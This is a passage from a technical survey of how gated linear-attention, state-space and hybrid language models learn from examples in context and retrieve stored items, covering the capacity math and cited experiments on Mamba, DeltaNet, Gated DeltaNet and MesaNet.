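Akyürek and colleagues then trained small networks to read from inside the models how often a symbol had followed the current context. For contexts of one or two symbols, the relative frequencies were easier to recover from transformers than from any other model, but transformers had no clear advantage on the raw counts. The weighted sum may explain this, since a gated layer can accumulate counts directly, as in the Markov-chain task, but needs other components to turn them into frequencies.

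More recent evidence shows that small differences in gating affect how well a model ignores distractors. In *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 80 to 90 million parameters on sequences from a fixed grammar and inserted symbols that broke its rules. Accuracy was 0.67 for a transformer, 0.64 for Mamba-2, 0.57 for Gated DeltaNet and 0.50 for GLA. The paper attributes Mamba-2's lead over GLA mainly to the link between Mamba-2's gate and its write strength, but the two architectures also differ in other ways. Because the models had learned the grammar during training, the task tests selective memory more than learning from examples.

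### Mechanisms in trained and pretrained models

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) used causal interventions on the internal computations of small models trained to recall a value from its key. In Mamba, the short convolution, not the recurrence, linked the key to its value. When the researchers removed the convolution in a harder version of the task, Mamba learned a mechanism more like that of attention. A map of the recurrence alone would therefore miss an important part of how ordinary Mamba solves this task.

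*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) is the closest work on pretrained models. It covers Mamba, Mamba-2, two hybrids and several transformers, all with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. One experiment consistently swapped the labels in classification tasks, so that "hate", for example, became "non-hate" in every demonstration. A model can then answer correctly only if it learns the new meaning from the prompt. All the models improved with these demonstrations, including Mamba-2 and the hybrid Zamba2, which had gained little from demonstrations with ordinary labels. Transformers gained most as the number of examples grew.

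Wang and colleagues then looked for function vectors, each of which is a head's average output at the last token of prompts that demonstrate one task. If adding this vector to a prompt without demonstrations makes the model perform the task, the head's output carries information about it. Adding the vectors worked in transformers, Mamba and the hybrids for tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. In the hybrids, most of the effect came from the attention layers.

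Adding function vectors had little effect in Mamba-2, but replacing the outputs of the same heads with an average reduced its performance about as much as in other models. These heads therefore affect the answer but don't carry a reusable description of the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2's heads may be too small to hold such a description. The comparison with the original Mamba is uneven because they treated each of its layers as a single head, so every intervention there changed a whole layer.

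On tasks that require understanding a passage, the effects were weaker and less consistent in all architectures. Adding the vectors to the recurrent part of the hybrids reduced accuracy.

These interventions act on a head's output, which already combines gates, write strengths, matches and values, so they can show that a head matters, but not that it weights the examples through its gates. The evidence that gates weight examples comes from small models trained on synthetic tasks, such as the Markov chain task in which Mamba's gate erased outdated counts.

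No published experiment appears to have shown that a pretrained language model uses its gates as example weights. A convincing test could use prompts in which some examples are clearly more relevant than others and record the cumulative gates and write strengths at the label tokens. If the theory applies, these values should predict how much each label affects the answer better than the key–query matches do alone. Editing the mask at the label tokens should also change the answer by a predictable amount, while the same edit at other tokens should have little effect.

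## Retrieving one item from the context, and layers with richer updates

In a regression prompt, every example helps to estimate $\beta$, so a layer can do well with weights that are only roughly right. Retrieval is less forgiving. To find one phone number in a long list, the layer needs one entry at full strength and all the others near zero, and it can't know which one until the query arrives. The unrolled sum shows the difficulty:

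$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (g_{i+1}\cdots g_t)\,(k_i^\top q_t)\, v_i.$$

The layer computes every earlier gate before it reads the query token, and the query token's own gate scales all past tokens equally. The relative cumulative gates therefore can't depend on which item the layer must retrieve. Only the match $k_i^\top q_t$ can select an item based on the query, and the keys overlap when the state is small.

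### How overlapping keys blur the answer

Suppose the layer has stored $n$ pairs whose keys are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, and the query equals key $j$. If pair $i$ has weight $\omega_i$ (its cumulative gate times any write strength), the output is

$$o = \omega_j v_j + \sum_{i\ne j}\omega_i\,(k_i^\top k_j)\,v_i.$$

The first term is the signal and the rest is noise, or cross-talk, as *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) calls it. Each overlap $k_i^\top k_j$ has mean zero and variance $1/d$. For values of length 1, the ratio of squared signal to expected squared noise is

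$$\frac{d\,\omega_j^2}{\sum_{i\ne j}\omega_i^2},$$

which is $d/(n-1)$ for equal weights. If we include pair $j$ in the denominator, the ratios for all $n$ items add up to $d$, whatever the weights are. A scalar gate that makes recent items clearer must therefore make older ones less clear. It can improve retrieval overall only by suppressing tokens that no query will ask about.

A ratio of 1 would be poor if each value were a single number. But a model that retrieves a word only has to tell the right value from $V-1$ others, and the noise spreads over all $d_v$ value coordinates. If the values are random too, a wrong value's score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/(d\,d_v)}$, while the right one scores about 1. The largest of $V$ such scores is typically $\sqrt{2\log V}$ standard deviations above zero, so retrieval succeeds more often than not when

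$$n < \frac{d\,d_v}{2\log V}.$$

For a 128 × 128 state and a vocabulary of 32,000, the limit is about 790 pairs.

Doubling the query vector doesn't help a linear layer retrieve one item, because signal and noise both double. In softmax attention, it gives the highest-scoring item a larger share of the weight, because the exponential turns a difference in scores into a ratio of weights. An item that scores 10 higher than each of 999 others gets 96% of the total weight.

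Ren, Li and Liu (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning*, compare how strong a match is enough for Mamba and for softmax attention to copy a past value. For Mamba, the sufficient match grows like $(1/g_{\min})^{L-1}$, where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest gate after the wanted token and $L$ is the length of the window that holds all strongly matching tokens. With a gate of 0.97, this factor is 20 for a window of 100 tokens and about $10^{13}$ for 1,000. For softmax attention, a score of order $\log L$ is enough. The Mamba condition is only sufficient, so Mamba may not need such large matches. The growth also disappears if the gates stay at 1.

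### How much a fixed state can hold

Some limits hold for any fixed-size memory, however a model uses it. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings exponentially longer than its size, while a model with a fixed-size state can't. *Direct access attention* (2026) treats this result as established for selective state-space models. The fixed-size model fails because a state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ strings, so beyond some length two different strings must leave the same state. Arda and colleagues note that the retrieval bounds of Wen and colleagues (2024) are also based on counting bits.

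These bounds are loose in practice. A 128 × 128 state stored in 16-bit numbers has 262,144 bits, which could in principle store about 17,500 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Trained linear layers retrieve roughly one item for every 30 to 36 state entries, or about 500 items for a state of this size.

Arora and colleagues (2023) introduced multi-query associative recall (MQAR) to measure retrieval from context. The prompt lists random key–value pairs and then repeats several of the keys, and the model must give the value for each. Attention solved the task easily, while recurrent models appeared to need a width close to the sequence length.

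Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, replace that rule of thumb with a formula. For a simplified Mamba with all gates at 1, the probability of recalling one of $N_f$ pairs is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f}}-\sqrt{2\log V}\right),$$

where $N$ and $D$ are the numbers of key and value coordinates, and $N_f$ is much larger than either. This has the same form as the signal-to-noise estimate above. They also prove that the number of state entries has to grow at least like $N_f\log V$ at fixed numerical precision, so no other way of using the state could improve on this growth rate.

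The researchers interpret the mechanism as hashing. The short convolution pairs each key with its value, and linear projections compress both into short vectors that remain nearly orthogonal. The resulting state looks like random numbers, but when they projected a trained model's state back onto the vocabulary, the stored pairs reappeared as distinct entries in a key-value table.

The formula agrees well with Lindqvist and Orvieto's separate measurements in trained linear attention. Multiplying the probability by $N_f$ gives the expected number of correct answers. For a state of $S=ND$ entries, this number peaks at about $S/32$ with a vocabulary of 8,192 and $S/36$ with 32,768. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured $S/32$ and $S/36$. Some of the agreement is luck, since Koren and colleagues' version for many queries predicts about $S/40$ and $S/46$, but both versions get the effect of vocabulary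 size right.

In Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, extra parameters made little difference at a fixed state size, but additional layers do help. Koren and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the number of layers times the state size, so two layers could hold about as much as one layer with twice the state. Their theory covers only the simplified model, but the full Mamba followed a curve of the same shape after they adjusted one constant by hand.

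### Finding a past input by its label

Arda and colleagues combine retrieval with in-context regression. Each input comes with one of $R$ keys, and the keys arrive in cycles of $R$ steps, in a new random order each cycle. The label at each step belongs to the input that came with the same key in the previous cycle. The delay between an input and its label varies from 1 to $2R-1$ steps, so the fixed filter that solves the delayed-label problem no longer works.

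The model has to find past inputs both to learn $\beta$ and to apply it. Learning tolerates some mistakes, because a label multiplied by an unrelated input averages out to zero. Applying $\beta$ to the wrong input just gives the wrong prediction. To measure this second ability, Arda and colleagues define the addressing capacity

$$\mathrm{Cap}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{N_t}\mathrm{corr}^2\big(f_j,\; x_j^\top\hat\beta_t\big).$$

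Here $N_t$ is the number of keys still to come in the current cycle, $f_j$ is the model's prediction if key $j$ comes next, and $x_j^\top\hat\beta_t$ is the Bayes prediction in that case. We compute the correlation with most of the history held fixed, so the predictions for the candidate keys vary independently. A model that predicts perfectly for every possible key has capacity $N_t$. If the capacity grows more slowly than $R$, regret grows in proportion to sequence length.

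Linear attention of any fixed depth fails this test at every width, even with all past tokens in its window. For state-space models with sigmoid gates in the first layer and fixed gates afterwards, the capacity is at most of order

$$D\,H\,d\,\log R,$$

with $D$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $d$ state coordinates per head. Such a model needs $DHd$ to be at least of order $R/\log R$, so its state must have nearly one coordinate per candidate. A construction with $2R$ coordinates per head succeeds, so the bound is nearly tight. For softmax attention, two layers with a width of order $\log R$ suffice, because nearly orthogonal keys for $R$ candidates fit in that many dimensions.

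The researchers then trained two-layer models on a bandit task with the same structure. They looked for the smallest width at which a model scored at least 0.8, where a score of 1 matches the Bayes predictor. For Mamba-2, width means the number of state entries per layer.

| Number of keys $R$ | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Mamba-2 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | not reached |

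Mamba-2's width grew like $R^2$, much faster than the theorem requires. Training may explain part of this gap. At $R=128$, the best score fell from 0.283 to 0.186 when the state doubled from 8,192 to 16,384 entries, even though the extra entries could have gone unused. Mamba-2 did succeed at $R=128$ on a simpler bandit, where its width again grew quadratically.

The transformer also stores past tokens, so the difference in width doesn't measure the difference in memory. At $R=64$, the transformer's two layers hold keys and values for 256 tokens at width 12, or 12,288 numbers, while Mamba-2's two states hold 8,192. If these trends continue, softmax attention will use less memory than Mamba-2 once $R$ is large enough.

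Mamba-2 didn't need token-dependent gates to succeed either. At $R=32$, a version whose gates ignored the input reached 0.8 in the same configurations as the full model. This version kept the nonlinear activations on its writes, which can also separate one key from another. A version with neither token-dependent gates nor these activations didn't reach 0.8 in any configuration.

### When training is the problem

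A model can also fail at recall because training never finds a solution that would fit in its state. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) repeated the MQAR comparison with a finer grid of learning rates. Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect within a narrow range that earlier experiments could miss, while attention worked across a wide range. With a suitable rate, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width.

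A single Mamba layer could also solve the task, but a single attention layer did no better than guessing until the researchers added a convolution. One-layer comparisons can therefore favour either family, depending on which components the models include.

The counting bounds hold for every learning rate, so Okpekpe and Orvieto go too far in concluding that the two families differ mainly in how well they train, not in what they can express. Their results don't contradict the capacity law, which depends on state size rather than width. With its default settings, a Mamba layer of width 64 has 2,048 state entries, enough for 64 pairs at one pair per 32 entries.

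Language models show the training problem more clearly. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million parameters on ordinary text, then gave them a passage twice in a row and had them predict each token of the second copy. For passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model was right 95.4% of the time, and DeltaNet, a linear model that uses the delta rule, was right 56% of the time. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was right about half the time, no better than without the first copy.

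After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens, so its state had already been large enough. However, the fine-tuning damaged it as a language model, and its accuracy on passages with no earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

The milder changes, repeating sentences and reweighting the loss, preserved more of the models' general ability. Together they raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four linear architectures, but also raised average perplexity by about 2.

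Gates can waste a layer's capacity if training doesn't set them to preserve what the layer stores. When single layers with equal state sizes were trained to copy 4,096 random tokens, linear attention got 91.4% right, a version with scalar gates 83.7%, and one with vector gates 66.8%. Kimi Delta Attention, which combines vector gates with the delta rule, got only 48.5%. In the vector-gated layers, training left many coordinates with gates too far below 1, so they repeatedly erased part of what the layer had stored. Yet Kimi Delta Attention had the best recall of the four linear architectures in language models trained on ordinary text, so accuracy at copying random tokens is a poor predictor of overall quality.

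### The delta rule: a new key can cancel an old entry

A scalar gate can't remove one association without shrinking all the others. The delta rule can, because it first looks up what the state already returns for the new key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

Here $\beta_t$ is a write strength between 0 and 1, not the regression vector. DeltaNet uses this update without a gate. The update multiplies the old state by the matrix $E_t = I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ and then adds the new pair at strength $\beta_t$, so substituting the recurrence into itself gives

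$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta_i\,\big(k_i^\top M_{i:t}\,q_t\big)\,v_i, \qquad M_{i:t} = E_{i+1}E_{i+2}\cdots E_t.$$

A product of matrices has replaced the product of gates.

If $k_j$ has length 1 and $\beta_j=1$, the matrix $E_j$ removes everything along $k_j$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. When a key repeats, the layer therefore erases its old value and keeps all pairs with perpendicular keys. This solves the duplicated-pair problem from the regression example. With $(0,1)\to -1$ between two copies of $(1,0)\to 2$, the state ends at $(2,-1)$ and the prediction for $(3,1)$ is 5. The delta rule works for perpendicular keys in any direction, whereas a vector gate can do this only if the keys lie along the coordinate axes.

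Overlapping keys still interfere under the delta rule. Let $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$, with both write strengths equal to 1. Reading the state with $k_2$ returns exactly $v_2$, but reading it with $k_1$ returns $0.64v_1+0.6v_2$. Ungated linear attention would return $v_1+0.6v_2$ for $k_1$ and $0.6v_1+v_2$ for $k_2$. The delta rule therefore retrieves the newest value exactly but reduces the weight on the older one from 1 to 0.64. Consistent with this, Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying models with the delta rule were 1.41 times as accurate on the last 16 tokens as on the first 16.

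In regression, with inputs as keys and labels as values, the delta rule is exactly the least mean squares (LMS) filter, which takes one gradient step on the squared error of the latest pair. It therefore performs the error correction that a plain Mamba layer lacks. But DeltaNet layers usually scale their keys to length 1, so each label would need the same scaling as its input.

The output is still a sum over past values, and we can still measure each coefficient exactly. But a coefficient no longer splits into a weight and a match, because later keys change the direction in which an old key responds. In the example, the query $(0,1)$ gives $v_1$ a coefficient of $-0.48$, although it is perpendicular to $k_1$. Theorems about the best scalar weights and their order therefore no longer apply. The limit on addressing capacity still applies, since Arda and colleagues' theorem also covers the delta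 rule in the first layer.

### Gated DeltaNet

The delta rule replaces one association at a time, so it can't quickly clear the state when the subject changes. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, add a scalar gate:

$$S_t = g_t\, S_{t-1}E_t+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top,$$

with the same matrix $E_t$ as in the delta rule. A number can move past a matrix in a product, so all the gates factor out:

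$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(g_{i+1}\cdots g_t)\;\beta_i\,\big(k_i^\top M_{i:t}\,q_t\big)\,v_i.$$

The cumulative gate remains a separate factor, with the same ordering as before, and a gate of zero still erases everything before it. In Kimi Delta Attention, the vector gates generally don't commute with the matrices, so the cumulative gate can't be factored out in this way.

Yang and colleagues tested whether models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens, could retrieve one item hidden in a longer text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

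| Hidden item and surrounding text | Length | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repeated filler | 4K | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| Passkey in repeated filler | 8K | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in essays | 4K | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long identifier in essays | 4K | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Repeated filler contains little worth storing, so the ungated DeltaNet retains the passkey while Mamba-2 loses it. Essays fill the state with competing associations, and gates help by removing some of them. This fits the signal-to-noise calculation, in which gates improve retrieval only by suppressing material that won't be queried. Gated DeltaNet combines gates with the delta rule, but its fixed-size state still limits retrieval, and its accuracy on numbers in essays fell to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens.

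The benefit was much smaller on six retrieval tasks with real documents. Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, compared with 29.8% for Mamba-2, 26.2% for DeltaNet and 37.0% for a transformer. Yang and colleagues suggest that small models make many repetition errors on these tasks regardless of their update rule, which would hide differences in memory.

### Solving the weighted regression

The delta rule corrects the error on one pair at a time. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, use a layer that finds the best fit to all pairs so far. At each step, it minimises

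$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^t \omega_{i,t}\,\|v_i-\Phi k_i\|^2+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top), \qquad \omega_{i,t}=g_{i+1}\cdots g_t,$$

where $\Phi$ is the matrix that maps keys to values and the second term is a penalty on large entries. The gate follows from the loss. If every step multiplies the old errors by $g_t$ and adds the new one, then the two sums needed for the solution obey the familiar recurrence:

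$$G_t=g_tG_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top, \qquad H_t=g_tH_{t-1}+k_tk_t^\top.$$

The output is

$$o_t = G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t = \sum_{i=1}^t\omega_{i,t}\,(k_i^\top q_t^*)\,v_i, \qquad q_t^*=(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t.$$

This is gated linear attention with a different query. The fixed preconditioner $P$ has given way to one computed from the prompt, and the cumulative gates are now exactly the weights of the regression being solved. (MesaNet also has an input gate, which multiplies each pair's weight.)

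With a negligible penalty, this layer returns the weighted least-squares slope of 2.45 in the five-token regression example, which a layer with a fixed $P$ couldn't compute. It also handles the duplicated pair correctly in either order, because $H_t$ records how often each direction has occurred.

This changes some conclusions about weights. If the keys are linearly independent, then as the penalty goes to zero the layer can fit every pair exactly, and any positive weights give the same answer. Weights matter when the pairs conflict or outnumber the key dimensions. The ordering constraint still applies to the loss weights when there is no input gate. But the formula for the best weights no longer applies, because it includes random-input noise that least squares largely removes.

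The solution requires a second state matrix and more computation. MesaNet approximates $q_t^*$ with an iterative solver. With zero iterations it is ordinary GLA, and each iteration takes roughly as much computation as another GLA layer. The main experiments used 30 iterations, though a stopping rule reduced the average to about 9 without hurting performance. The heads that needed the most iterations often had gates close to 1.

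*Gated KalmaNet* presents a layer that uses the same weighted loss but handles numerical errors differently. Inverting $H_t$ in 16-bit arithmetic can greatly amplify rounding errors, so the layer sets the penalty to $a\|H_t\|_F$, a fixed fraction $a$ of the matrix's overall size. The condition number, which measures this amplification, then can't exceed $(a+1)/a$. With $a=0.02$, for example, the limit is 51. The penalty also scales with the data, so if all inputs and labels in a regression prompt double, $G_t$, $H_t$ and the penalty all quadruple, and the estimated slope stays the same.

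Both designs improve recall over other recurrent layers. Gated KalmaNet had the highest MQAR accuracy in its comparison, and it beat the recurrent baselines on long-document question answering by more than 10% in relative terms. With one billion parameters, MesaNet averaged 41.8% on in-context recall, compared with 39.6% for GLA, 39.5% for Gated DeltaNet and 37.7% for Mamba-2. A transformer reached 52.3%, so solving the regression exactly closed less than a fifth of the gap between GLA and the transformer. A better fit can't restore associations that the state no longer distinguishes, and ordinary training may not teach the layer to store the right ones.

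### What a few attention layers add

Hybrids avoid the problem by keeping the past keys and values in some layers. When a query arrives, these layers can compare it with every stored key, and the exponential lets them put most of the weight on one. The cache still grows with the text, but only in the attention layers. If one layer in four uses full attention, as in some recent large models, the cache is about a quarter the size of a transformer's.

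Yang and colleagues combined Gated DeltaNet with attention over a sliding window of 2,000 tokens. This raised the average on the six tasks with real documents from 30.6% to 39.0%, and a version that also included Mamba-2 layers reached 40.1%. Both hybrids scored higher than the transformer, which averaged 37.0%, so the recurrent layers seem to contribute something besides saving memory. But the researchers cut the inputs to 2,000 tokens, so the attention window covered almost all of each input, and the test doesn't show that such a hybrid can retrieve an item from beyond its window.

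Arda and colleagues didn't test hybrids, but their theory suggests why a few attention layers may be enough. Convolutions can pair inputs with labels at a known distance, a recurrent state can accumulate the evidence efficiently, and softmax attention can find an item by its content with a small width.

The weighted sum still describes each recurrent layer in a hybrid exactly, but it no longer limits the whole model. A token whose cumulative gate has fallen to zero in every recurrent layer can still determine the answer through an attention layer. Attention weights can also be set after the query arrives, which helps when a prompt contains two tasks and the user might ask about either. If the tokens indicate which task they belong to, a softmax layer can give the relevant examples more weight, whereas a single recurrent layer has to fix their relative gates before the query arrives.
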